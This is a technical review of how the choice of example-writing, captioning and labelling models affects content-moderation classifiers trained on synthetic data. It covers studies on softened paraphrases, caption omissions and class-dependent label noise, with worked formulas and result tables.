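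Casula and colleagues tested the classifiers on held-out posts from the same corpus and on two other datasets. Multi-Domain Agreement contains tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, and HateCheck contains 3,727 examples designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. The scores are macro F1, and each range covers the results for the three generator models.

| Test set | Original posts only | Paraphrases only | Paraphrases and original posts |
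|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.811 | 0.754–0.772 | 0.809–0.812 |
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 0.507 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.583–0.593 |
| HateCheck | 0.386 | 0.603–0.665 | 0.558–0.619 |

Adding the original posts reduced the range across generators from 0.018 to 0.003 on the corpus those posts came from, but on HateCheck the range stayed at about 0.06. A shared base set therefore seems to hide the generator's influence on test data that resemble the set, but not on other data. The results for *HarmAug* fit this pattern, with a range in AUPRC of 0.012 on WildGuardMix and 0.097 on ToxicChat.

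The ranking of the generator models again depends on the test. Of the classifiers trained only on paraphrases, those trained on paraphrases from Mixtral, the largest of the three generators, scored lowest on Measuring Hate Speech but tied for highest on HateCheck, at 0.665. Those trained on Llama-2 Chat's paraphrases did clearly worse on HateCheck, at 0.603.

Two annotators then read 1,000 paraphrases from each model, half of them based on hateful posts. Llama-2 Chat refused or merely described the post in 14% of cases, Mistral in 11% and Mixtral in 5%. Softened language was a much bigger problem. Almost half of the paraphrases no longer matched their original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. This must have happened to roughly half or more of the hateful posts. An insult might become a stiff request to "kindly halt this conduct". A refusal filter would catch the refusals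 and descriptions but miss these softened paraphrases.

All three models softened the text, including Mistral and Mixtral, which had no official moderation mechanisms. More than a third of the paraphrases also dropped the reference to the group the post was about, especially when it concerned gender, race or sexuality. Among the words most typical of the hateful class, ordinary words such as "woman" and "homosexual" replaced slurs. Casula and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on this text could learn to treat those words as signs of hate. Switching between these models would not have solved this, because all three had the same defect.

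Surprisingly, such badly labelled data helped on unfamiliar test sets. Casula and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing adds lexical variety and makes the student less reliant on the keywords in the original posts. Another possible explanation is that training on mild text labelled as hateful makes the student flag more posts in general, which would raise its score on test sets where a student trained on the original posts flags too few.

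The effect of a label filter is consistent with both explanations. In a second version of the experiment, a classifier trained on the original posts removed every paraphrase whose predicted label differed from the inherited one. The hateful share of the training data fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%, which left roughly 400 hateful paraphrases from Llama-2 Chat and 900 from Mistral. Scores on Measuring Hate Speech rose to between 0.802 and 0.808, but scores on HateCheck fell to between 0.346 and 0.371. Filtering lowered the HateCheck score by about 0.26 to 0.30, several times as much as switching between any of the generator models changed it.

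According to Casula and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers trained on real data generally beat those trained only on synthetic data, particularly on subjective tasks. Of the three datasets, only Measuring Hate Speech gave results that agree with this. Safety policy categories often call for judgement, so the finding is a reason to keep some human-labelled examples in a safety classifier's training data, whichever model writes the rest.

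### Writing new posts from a small sample

Developers with little labelled data depend more on the model that writes their examples. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) simulated this shortage by starting from 1,000 posts and asking six models to write enough new ones for a dataset of 31,000. The models ranged from T5 Large, with 770 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Three were base models and the other three were their instruction-tuned versions.

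Each writer was used in four ways. It was either fine-tuned on the 1,000 posts or shown three examples at a time, in each case with or without a named target group, such as a religion or an age group. Every writer made 50,000 attempts at hateful posts and 50,000 at harmless ones. A classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts then discarded any new post that did not appear to have the requested label. A DeBERTa student trained on the remaining posts, with five runs per condition.

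Across all 24 combinations of model and method, macro F1 ranged from 0.774 to 0.801, against 0.773 without augmentation. Llama 3.1 base alone ranged from 0.778 to 0.801, depending on the method. The six models' best scores fell between 0.791 and 0.801, about the range that chance would produce. T5 Large's best score was 0.798, practically the same as that of a model ten times its size. Picking each model's best result after the fact inflates all six scores, but these figures give little reason to pay for a larger model.

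The clearest failure was that one generator produced too few usable posts. When the generators received three examples and no target group, five of the six led to classifier scores between 0.791 and 0.798. The sixth, Flan-T5, led to 0.774, hardly better than no augmentation. Only about 300 of its hateful posts passed the filter, compared with up to 15,000 for other generators. A low yield did not always hurt the classifier, however. OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, yielded about 500 hateful posts when fine-tuned with target groups and 15,000 when fine-tuned without them. The classifier did no worse with the smaller set, scoring 0.783 against 0.774 with the larger one, where scores varied widely between runs.

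EDA did well here too. Only one of the 24 combinations exceeded its macro F1 of 0.799, and none matched its F1 of 0.714 on the hateful class. Casula and Tonelli gave EDA the same number of new examples as the language models, so extra data doesn't explain its scores. Since EDA costs almost nothing to run and never refuses, any swap test of writers should include it. If the best writer can't beat it, the developer has no reason to choose between writers. However, EDA can only vary existing posts, so it would add nothing in a policy category that has no examples yet.

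Results for particular target groups varied more and are too noisy to rank the generator models. F1 for hateful posts about religion ranged from 0.461 to 0.589 across the combinations, compared with 0.601 for EDA, and standard deviations between runs were as high as 0.10. Two rows of the published table have identical figures for every group, which looks like a copying error.

### When the writer also supplies the answer

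*MisSynth*, which is about logical fallacies rather than safety, compared four OpenAI models as generators and found a much larger gap between the best and worst than *HarmAug* did. Training on the worst generator's examples raised the macro F1 of the student model, Phi-4, from 0.550 to 0.621, while training on the best generator's examples raised it to 0.705.

One likely reason is that each generator model in *MisSynth* chose the fallacy class as well as writing the text, so switching models changed the wording, the labels and the mix of classes together. GPT-5, the best of the four, put 7% of its examples in the fallacy of exclusion class, which makes up 28% of the test set. No separate labeller corrected the generators' mistakes, and the training set contained no human-written examples to dilute them.

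The comparison is also noisier than it looks. Classifiers trained on the best and worst writers' examples differ in accuracy by about 15 of the 454 test items. One of the nine classes has only six test items, so a single changed verdict there can move macro F1 by about 0.01. In an earlier experiment in the same study, which used only o4-mini as the writer, increasing the training set from 2,344 to 2,984 examples lowered macro F1 from 0.690 to 0.647. That drop is half the gap between the best and worst writers. The experimenters also chose the amount of data by testing o4-mini's examples, then used the same settings for the other three writers.

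Still, more capable models did not consistently rank higher. GPT-5 came first, but o4-mini (0.690) beat GPT-4.1 (0.653) and o3 (0.621), the larger reasoning model. Together with Gemma's result in *HarmAug*, this suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how useful a model's examples will be, at least among models that can all write adequate ones.

The case is different when the generator can't do the task. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of examples across subjects where the generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was strong or weak. Gemini also generated the answers. They trained Gemma 3 4B on the data ten times per condition. They used only one generator, so the study doesn't compare generators.

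On grade-school mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash itself scores 88%, difficult examples helped the student more than easy ones. With 64,000 training items, the student trained on the hardest 40% of the data was 10 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on the easiest 40%. On a set of law examination questions, where Gemini scores 57%, adding more examples improved the student only when the examples were easy. An automatic check by Gemini rejected 61% of the law examples, compared with 2 to 9% in the other subjects. Davidson and colleagues suspect that Gemini's answers to hard legal questions were too often wrong. This explanation fits the results but has not been tested, and the subjects differ in many other ways.

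The same could happen with a safety policy. Developers often want examples close to the boundary, such as the harmless twins in *HaloGuard 1.0*, and a writer that misinterprets the policy is most likely to get these wrong. In a label-first pipeline, a developer could first have each candidate writer classify a few hundred human-labelled borderline cases. A writer that often misclassifies them should produce only clear-cut examples, or a separate labeller should label its borderline ones.

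Davidson and colleagues also found that the student's accuracy on one cybersecurity task rose from 40% to about 65% and then levelled off, not far below the writer's 70%. On the mathematics task, accuracy kept improving with more data, and the student's best score of 75% was further from the writer's 88%. A stronger writer might therefore help most when the student has nearly caught up with the current one. Davidson and colleagues expect their data to improve as the underlying models do, but showing this would require a swap test.

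### Narrowing the candidates

A developer can rule out many generators before training any classifiers. A pilot of perhaps 1,000 requests per policy category shows how often each generator refuses and how many of its examples pass the filters. Such a pilot would have revealed Flan-T5's shortage of hateful posts. Reading a sample of the harmful examples shows whether the generator softens them. People should do at least part of this reading, because a filter's results can be ambiguous. In the study by Casula and colleagues, the filter removed nearly all the hateful paraphrases, and the experimenters couldn't tell from this whether the text or the filter was at fault.

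When comparing the remaining generators, the choice of test set matters more than the number of candidates. The test set should include prompts from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, preferably real traffic from the service, because held-out examples from the base set can favour the wrong generator. If a small generator matches a large one on this test set, both on average and in the weakest policy category, the money saved by using it may be better spent on human labels for that category.

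## Choosing the model that captions the images

Some pipelines turn each image into text before a language model labels it, so the labeller's only information about the image comes from the caption. No published safety study appears to have swapped both the captioner and the labeller and retrained a classifier on the resulting labels. Nobody has yet shown, therefore, that the classifier depends little on either model, or that any competent captioner will work with any labeller. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) has a similar design, with two captioners and several language models, but those language models clean up the captions and don't assign labels. The closest figures come from a study that swapped captioners and decision models without training a classifier on their output.

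### Three captioners and two moderation models

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text and return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. One of their test sets has about 3,700 posts from the social network Bluesky, each with a real moderation decision. Because neither model accepts images, a captioner first wrote a neutral description of the media in each post. Mazzoni and Failla repeated the test with three captioners, with and without five similar posts and the decisions on them as precedents. These are Jev's results, in per cent, when it chose between "safe" and "unsafe":

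| Input to Jev | Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3.5-4B | MiniCPM-V 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and caption | Accuracy | 84.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| Post and caption | Recall | 72.6 | 72.9 | 82.1 |
| With five precedents | Accuracy | 86.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| With five precedents | Recall | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.9 |

Without precedents, Jev's recall on unsafe posts was nearly 10 points higher with MiniCPM's captions than with Qwen's, and its precision was also slightly higher, at 75.8% compared with 73.7%. The gap in recall is about five times its standard error. Accuracy hides most of the effect on unsafe posts because about 70% of the posts are safe. It varied across captioners by only 2.8 points without precedents and 1.7 with them. Mazzoni and Failla removed duplicates separately for each captioner, so the three sets of posts differ, but by at most 16 posts, which is too few to explain the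 gap in recall.

Giving Jev precedents halved the gap in recall. One possible reason is that the earlier posts came with captions from the same captioner, which gave Jev examples of how that captioner describes violations. A developer could try the same with a labeller by adding a few correctly labelled examples to its prompt.

Replacing Jev with Laya changed accuracy by 20 to 40 points, far more than any change of captioner. But Laya's accuracy stayed below 70% in every condition, lower than if it had called every post safe, so this result doesn't show that labellers generally matter more than captioners. With Laya, accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points between captioners, so a developer who tested captioners only with Laya would have missed MiniCPM's advantage.

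The text of the posts may have supplied some of what the captions left out, so the choice of captioner could matter more for images with no accompanying text.

### What the caption leaves out

For a labeller that sees only the caption, recall on harmful images is

R = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where *m* is the share of harmful images whose captions mention the hazard, *a* is the share of those captions that the labeller flags, and *b* is the share of the other captions that it flags.

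In an invented example, captioner A mentions the hazard for 90% of harmful images and captioner B for 75%. The labeller flags 95% of the captions that mention a hazard and 5% of those that don't.

- Captioner A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86
- Captioner B: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725

Of 1,000 harmful images, 140 would enter the training data labeled "safe" if the developer used captioner A, and 275 would with captioner B.

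A better labeller can't make up for this. Even one that flagged every caption with a hazard and no others would have a recall of only 75% with captioner B. It could find more harmful images by flagging vague captions more readily, but it would also mislabel many more safe ones. Suppose the collection also contains 9,000 safe images, none with a hazard in the caption, and the labeller flags 30% of captions without a hazard instead of 5%. With captioner B, it would find about 63 more harmful images and wrongly label 2,250 more safe ones as unsafe.

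The difference in recall between the two captioners is (0.90 − 0.75) × (*a* − *b*), or 13.5 points here. With a poor labeller that flags 60% of captions with a hazard and 40% of those without, the difference would be only 3 points. This may be why the choice of captioner affected Laya so little.

Captioners can also describe hazards that aren't in the image. If captioner B did this for 2% of the safe images, the original labeller would mark 6.8% of all the safe images as unsafe instead of 5%.

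How much the captioner's errors affect the student depends on their pattern. A student that takes images as input may still learn correctly despite scattered omissions, because most similar images have the right label. If the captioner regularly misses the same thing, such as a small knife in a crowd, most examples of it will be labeled "safe" and the student will probably learn to classify them that way. A student that also uses captions in deployment has a further problem, because the knife will be missing from those captions even if every training label was correct.

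### Obvious and subtle hazards

Most captioners will mention a burning car or a gun in the middle of the picture. They are more likely to differ on small details and on harm that depends on context. To extend the example, suppose that three quarters of the harmful images show an obvious hazard and one quarter a subtle one.

| Hazard | A mentions it | B mentions it | Label recall with A | Label recall with B |
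|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 98% | 96% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| Subtle | 66% | 12% | 64.4% | 15.8% |
| All harmful images | 90% | 75% | 86.0% | 72.5% |

On a test set of obvious hazards, the captioners would differ by less than 2 points, and students trained on the resulting labels would probably score about the same. On subtle hazards, the captioners would differ by almost 49 points.

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of harm that depends on context. A model explains how to get past a lock, and only the picture shows that the lock belongs to an electrical distribution box that the user has no right to open. If a caption described the box as "a metal cabinet with a lock", a labeller would have much less reason to flag the exchange.

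Experiments on ordinary images also suggest that captions matter most when the decision depends on fine detail. In *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026), captions of detailed visual patterns worked better than other captions for classifying textures, but the kind of caption made little difference for flowers and pets. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) trained captioners to lose less information, partly by rewarding captions that matched relevant images in a search. That reward improved the scores for objects and attributes by about 11% each and the score for relations between objects by 17%, though these are different measures and only roughly comparable. Relations often make an image harmful, since a kitchen knife on a chopping board and one held to someone's throat involve many of the same objects.

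A developer can test captioners on pairs of images that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. If a captioner describes both images in the same words, a labeller who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. *SafetyPairs* (2025) generated such pairs and tested them on guard models that were shown the images themselves. The pairs were generally harder for these models than images from LlavaGuard, an earlier image-safety project, regardless of the decision threshold.

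### Replacing the image with a caption

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether a guard can use captions instead of images. Their guard, GuardTrace-VL, checks a question with its image, the reasoning of the model that answered it, and the final answer. They replaced the images with captions from Qwen3-VL-8B and gave the resulting text to three text-only guards. On a test set built around jailbreak images, GuardTrace-VL had an F1 of 92.4%, compared with 88.9% for ReasoningShield, the best of the text-only guards.

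They conclude that captions cannot fully convey visual safety cues. This is plausible, but the guards also differed in their training, and GuardTrace-VL's training data came from much the same pipeline as the test set. On the same jailbreak images, a small text guard given captions did better than two larger models that saw the images, GPT-5 (F1 of 87.6%) and Llama Guard 4 (81.1%). This suggests that training accounts for at least part of GuardTrace-VL's lead.

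The test may also understate how much information the captions lost. The reasoning that the guards checked came from models that had seen the image, so it probably repeated some details that the caption left out. Training two copies of the same student model, one on images and one on captions, with the same human labels would isolate the effect of captions.

### Nine captioners and perceived street safety

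The widest comparison of captioners comes from outside content moderation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used nine captioning models to predict how safe a street feels to pedestrians. The labels come from people's ratings of street scenes, and there is no policy to break. The design is still useful because a classifier learned from each captioner's text while the later steps stayed the same. The table shows seven of the nine models.

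| Captioner | Median words per caption | Macro F1, 49 images | Macro F1, 99 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 247 | 0.829 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 214 | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| Florence-2-base | 39 | 0.697 | 0.613 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 121 | 0.650 | 0.630 |
| BLIP-base | 10 | 0.639 | 0.566 |
| BLIP-2 | 10 | 0.591 | 0.611 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 11 | 0.564 | 0.588 |

The ranges, 0.27 on one image set and 0.14 on the other, are much wider than anything in the Bluesky test. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions. Parkinson and colleagues asked the two Qwen models to describe each scene with attention to how safe it felt, and those models also wrote by far the longest captions. Without them, the ranges are 0.13 and 0.06. A single captioner's settings mattered too. With a wider search over possible wordings, BLIP-base's captions grew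 from 10 to 98 words and its score on the smaller set rose from 0.639 to 0.730, though its score on the larger set barely changed.

The image sets are tiny, and the study reports the best of ten classifiers for each captioner, a choice that typically raises the score by about 0.045. The order of the weaker captioners also changes between the two sets. The results are therefore some reason to prefer a captioner that writes detailed descriptions tailored to the task, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the models.

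Scores also depended on how later steps processed the captions. With the same captions from the larger Qwen model, four ways of turning text into numbers gave scores from 0.698 to 0.830 on the smaller set. A developer who compares captioners using a crude text classifier may be measuring mostly what that classifier can use.

Using captions did not reduce accuracy overall. A classifier that instead used image features from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, reached 0.796 and 0.696, about the same as with the best captioner. But a higher benchmark score did not mean closer agreement with local people, who rated 494 street images. The deployed pipeline's predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with their ratings, compared with 0.250 for a pipeline that had scored 44% higher on the benchmark.

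### Good captions for search can be bad for classification

Captions can also be used to train a vision model to match images or videos with their descriptions. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which used Facebook and Instagram data, synthetic captions made the model much better at retrieving videos than users' captions did, but less accurate at classifying them. The researchers suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions, and had a small language model rewrite the text. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports the same trade-off for images. Its generated captions improved retrieval by 27% over the original captions but reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, by 36%.

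Lost detail may be part of the explanation, along with repetition. An original caption may name a breed of dog or a model of car where a generated one says "a small dog" or "a red car". The general wording still helps to find the picture, but it leaves out the word a classifier needs to tell breeds apart. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a caption that mentions "a flag with a symbol" but not the extremist group that uses it. Neither study concerns safety labels, so this is only a reason to test captions on the classification task itself.

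*LAION-BVD* compared candidate captioners by CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP matches a caption to its image. CLIPScore takes little compute and needs no human labels, but it may not reflect the part of a caption that determines the safety label. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a safety signal in a racing simulator, where CLIP compared each frame with four fixed captions about safe driving and four about danger. Before a collision, the match with the safe captions was 0.527 standard deviations lower than at collision-free moments in the same run. When Tetteh and Fleming rewrote the safe captions as negations, the match was still 0.507 lower. With captions about unrelated scenes, it was 0.441 higher.

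CLIP's scores therefore depended mainly on the setting that the captions shared, a racing car on a track, and much less on the claims made about it. The experiment used no captioner, and the caption rewrites used only one small version of CLIP. But if the result applies to captions of real images, "a man pointing a gun" and "a man not pointing a gun" could get similar scores for the same photograph. A developer who filters captions by CLIPScore should check separately that the hazard is described correctly.

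### Refusals and softened descriptions

Safety training that may be right for a public chatbot can make the same model a poor captioner for moderation data, because it can stop the model from describing the images that a safety classifier needs. *PSA-VLM* (2024), which presents a method for making vision-language models safer, shows a model refusing to caption an image because it may contain unsafe information. Its scoring guide for pornographic images gives 9 or 10 points to a model that refuses to discuss them and explains why, and 1 or 2 to a model that engages directly with the content. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) measures how well its method suppresses explicit content in captions of real pornographic and otherwise unsafe images.

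A language model used to tidy captions after they are written can also soften them. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* reports that language models asked to clean or explain toxic comments and hateful memes censored or paraphrased the explicit words, which are often the strongest evidence of hatefulness. Casula and colleagues found similar softening when they used language models to reword hateful posts.

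These sources show that refusal and softening occur, but not how often they would affect a labelling pipeline. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes a test that a developer could adapt. The test prompts models to describe images from 12 categories of harm, and a judge model decides whether each response contains a description. The judge accepts any mention of the background, the style or the text in the image, so "a man in a dimly lit room" would pass even if the man is holding a knife to someone. The test therefore detects outright refusals, but a developer would need a second check for descriptions that leave out the hazard.

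The way the pipeline handles refusals also affects the dataset. Suppose a captioner refuses 20% of 1,000 harmful images and 1% of 9,000 safe ones. If the developer discards all 290 refused images, the dataset loses a fifth of its harmful images, probably the most explicit ones. If the labeller treats a refusal as a caption that mentions no hazard, it wrongly labels 200 harmful images as safe. If it marks every refused image as unsafe, only 69% of those labels are correct. The safest course is to send refused images to people or to a labeller that works from the image itself.

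### Checking captioners before training

The first thing to measure is how often each captioner's captions include the hazard, because this doesn't require training a student. People look at perhaps 200 harmful images per policy category, write down what breaks the policy in each, and then check whether each captioner's captions include it. If a captioner includes the hazard in 75% of 200 captions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a difference like the one between captioners A and B would be clear. The same people should also check captions of safe images for invented hazards.

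*SafeCap* gives each model's captions to the same frozen text-only model and has it answer from them. To measure how much the labeller loses by relying on captions, the developer can adapt this test by using the intended labeller as the frozen model and scoring its labels against the gold labels. This also shows whether the labeller can use the extra detail in a longer caption.

The captioning prompt should be tested separately. It could ask for anything that might break the policy, though this risks more invented hazards. The prompt must not depend on whether the image is actually harmful. In *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), which describes a video moderation system, the training captions highlight potential violations when a video is inappropriate. That is a reasonable way to teach a model what violations look like. But if a captioner is told which images are harmful, a labeller that reads its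 captions will look more accurate than it would be on new images.

A labeller that accepts images can work without captions, as Gemini did when Google built the training data for *ShieldGemma 2*. Parkinson and colleagues prefer captions because anyone can read the text behind a decision and dispute it. A developer who wants such a record can store a caption with each image and still have the labeller judge the image itself.

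## Choosing the model that assigns the labels

The labeller decides whether each example violates the policy, and the student learns to make the same decisions. Changing the writer mostly changes which examples the student sees. If two writers cover the same range of content and one accurate labeller judges both sets, the students should become more alike as the data grow. A different labeller changes the labels themselves, and more data only make the student better at reproducing them. Lee and colleagues compared six writers but used Llama-Guard-3 as the labeller throughout, so they couldn't measure this effect.

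The source of the labels matters even when all of them come from people. *ModelCitizens* (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect toxicity, each on different labels: those from members of the group a text concerns, those from people outside it, and the majority vote of both. All three beat the original model, and the one trained on group members' labels was consistently the best. Such a ranking also depends on who labels the test set, since a model has an advantage when the same kind of annotator labeled its training data.

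### How one-sided errors move the boundary

Take a group of items that look alike to the student, of which a share *p* truly break the policy. With correct labels and enough data, the student learns *p* and flags these items if *p* exceeds 0.5. Now suppose that the labeller misses a share *m* of harmful items and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. It will mark a share

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

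of the group as unsafe. The student learns *q* instead of *p*, so it flags the items only if *q* exceeds 0.5, which means

p > (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f)

as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. If the labeller misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the boundary is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. The student lets through every group in which between 50% and 69% of the items are harmful. With the two error rates exchanged, the boundary falls to 0.31 and the student flags many groups that are mostly safe.

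If both error rates have the same value *e*, the boundary is (0.5 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is always 0.5. For example, a labeller that gets 20% of each class wrong leaves the boundary in place. On data with 10% harmful items, the labeller in the first example is more accurate than this one (92.5% compared with 80%), but it moves the boundary.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues call these errors class-conditional because the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that symmetric errors below a rate of 0.5 don't change the best decision rule a student can reach with unlimited data, whereas class-dependent errors typically do. With limited data, symmetric errors still do harm because the student needs more examples to average them out.

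A labeller's misses are less likely to make the student miss clear violations than ambiguous ones. When *p* is 1, the labeller in the first example still marks 70% of the group as unsafe, so the student flags it. But if a labeller misses more than half of all harmful items, it marks most of the group as safe even when *p* is 1, and the student flags nothing.

If the errors are random within each class, a developer can undo the shift. A higher *p* always gives a higher *q*, so the student still ranks items correctly. Its AUPRC would hardly change, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would fall. In the first example, lowering the threshold to 0.375 (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.05) restores the original decisions. Natarajan and colleagues instead adjust the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to compensate for the errors, as does *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014).

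These corrections require the labeller's error rates. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), a learner can learn the Bayes classifier without them only when there are two balanced classes. Safety data are rarely balanced, so the developer has to measure the labeller's errors against gold labels.

### Labellers that err in opposite directions

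*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports human labels for 4,000 responses from vision-language models to prompts that combine an image with a short text, such as a picture of bleach and a question about drinking it. About 181 of the responses were unsafe. The paper then tests how well eight models reproduce the labels. For four of these models, the table shows error rates, calculated from their published precision and recall, and the boundary that the formula gives.

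| Labeller | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Student's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 18% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 3% | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 80% | 1% | None: it flags nothing |

GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL have nearly the same macro F1 (0.60 and 0.63), but a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels would be overcautious, while one trained on Qwen2-VL's would be useless. The other four models, including three built for safety assessment, also missed at least 80% of the unsafe responses. All eight models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer errors. The difference in the direction of the errors is still a reason to report missed and wrongly flagged items separately. For example, human reviewers found 94.3% accuracy in their sample of *SafeAtlas-VL*, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors were mostly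 missed or wrongly flagged items.

The formula assumes that the labeller is equally likely to miss any harmful item, which is rarely true. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) distinguishes such random errors from errors that depend on an item's features. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes that the damage to a classifier depends on which inputs are mislabelled.

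Suppose a labeller misses 15% of openly harmful requests and 90% of those in coded language, and coded requests make up a fifth of the total. Its overall miss rate is again 30%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of safe items, the student's boundary for open requests is 0.56, close to where it should be. For coded requests, the student lets through even those that are certain to be violations. Lowering the threshold to 0.375 wouldn't help, because the student's score for those violations is only about 0.10.

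### Two Qwen labellers and one student

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets. They kept the texts the same but changed who labelled them, using people, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 billion parameters, or the version with 7 billion. Each labeller received a task description and three solved examples, and could answer only with the number of a class.

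The datasets were film reviews (positive or negative), product listings in four categories, sentences from party manifestos (about the past, present or future) and tweets (hate speech, offensive language or neither). The table gives the student's macro F1 in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Training labels | Film reviews | Product listings | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
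| Gold | 93.82 ± 0.29 | 96.23 ± 0.22 | 79.38 ± 0.54 | 75.24 ± 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.31 ± 0.16 | 66.62 ± 3.69 | 41.91 ± 3.68 | 65.18 ± 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.94 ± 0.20 | 92.88 ± 0.76 | 60.62 ± 7.96 | 56.53 ± 5.04 |

Film reviews are easy enough that the choice of labeller hardly mattered. The larger labeller was 26 points better for product listings and 19 points better for manifestos. It was almost 9 points worse for the tweets, the only safety data among the four datasets. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so variation in training is unlikely to explain it. But Lu and Smith don't state whether they generated new labels for each run. If all five runs shared one set, the comparison is between two particular sets of labels.

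Accuracy on the tweets fell much less than macro F1, from 91.1% with gold labels to 83.9% with the 7B model's labels. Most of the tweets are in the offensive class, so that class dominates accuracy. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labeler and the student did worst on the rare classes, which include hate speech. Some of these errors may be due to the gold labels, however. The dataset's annotators often marked sexist remarks as merely offensive, so a labeler that called such a remark hate speech would count as wrong.

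Both labellers belong to the same model family, so the test compares model sizes but not differences between developers, such as what their models label as hateful. The labellers are also small, and Lu and Smith accept that their warning may matter less as models improve. The result is strong evidence that a labeller can do serious damage on a toxicity task, but weak evidence about how to choose between two capable ones.

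### Why more data does not remove the error

Lu and Smith split the student's expected error into two parts:

Error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Here P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the probability that the labeller assigns that label, and P̂ is the student's estimate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. E is the average over the training sets the labeller could have produced.

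The first term depends only on the labeller, so generating more labels can't reduce it. The second term is the student's error in imitating the labeller, which shrinks as the training data grows. In the experiments, students trained on generated labels stopped improving sooner than those trained on gold labels, as the formula predicts.

But a larger divergence doesn't always mean more wrong verdicts. If the labeller misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a group of items whose true probability of harm is 0.60 gets a labelled probability of 0.44. The divergence is about 0.05, and the verdict changes. If both error rates are 20%, a group at 0.95 moves to 0.77. The divergence is more than twice as large, about 0.12, but the verdict stays the same.

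Generated labels also made individual verdicts less stable. With gold labels, 88.5% of the verdicts on tweets were identical in all five runs, compared with 47.4% for the 3B model's labels and 77.5% for the 7B model's. On the manifestos, the figures were 82.0%, 50.0% and 30.5%, in the same order. A service that retrained a student on generated labels could start blocking posts it used to allow, even if its policy and data hadn't changed.

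Lu and Smith conclude that a larger labeller doesn't reduce the instability. The manifesto results support this, but the tweet results are mixed. Individual verdicts of tweets were steadier with the larger labeller, while the standard deviation of macro F1 rose from 1.9 to 5.0.

They suggest that the student's own errors grow where the labeller is furthest from the truth, but say they have no rigorous account of this. Random labelling errors may contribute in a simpler way. In the 30% and 5% example, *q* can only range from 0.05 to 0.70. An example that is certainly a violation is then 0.20 above the threshold instead of 0.50, so a smaller disturbance in training can push it below the threshold.

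### Two repairs that use human labels

Lu and Smith tried two ways of finding the 7B model's wrong labels and replacing them with human ones. The first ranks texts by the entropy of the labeller's predictions,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the labeller gives to class y. Entropy is highest when the labeller spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Lu and Smith replaced the labels of the most uncertain 5% or 25% of texts, though their results don't specify which share each figure refers to.

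This worked badly. On the tweets, macro F1 rose only from 56.5 to 61.4, and the share of stable verdicts fell from 77.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, even though correct labels had replaced some of the generated ones. A likely reason is that the labeller made many of its errors with high confidence, so ranking by uncertainty would have left them in the data.

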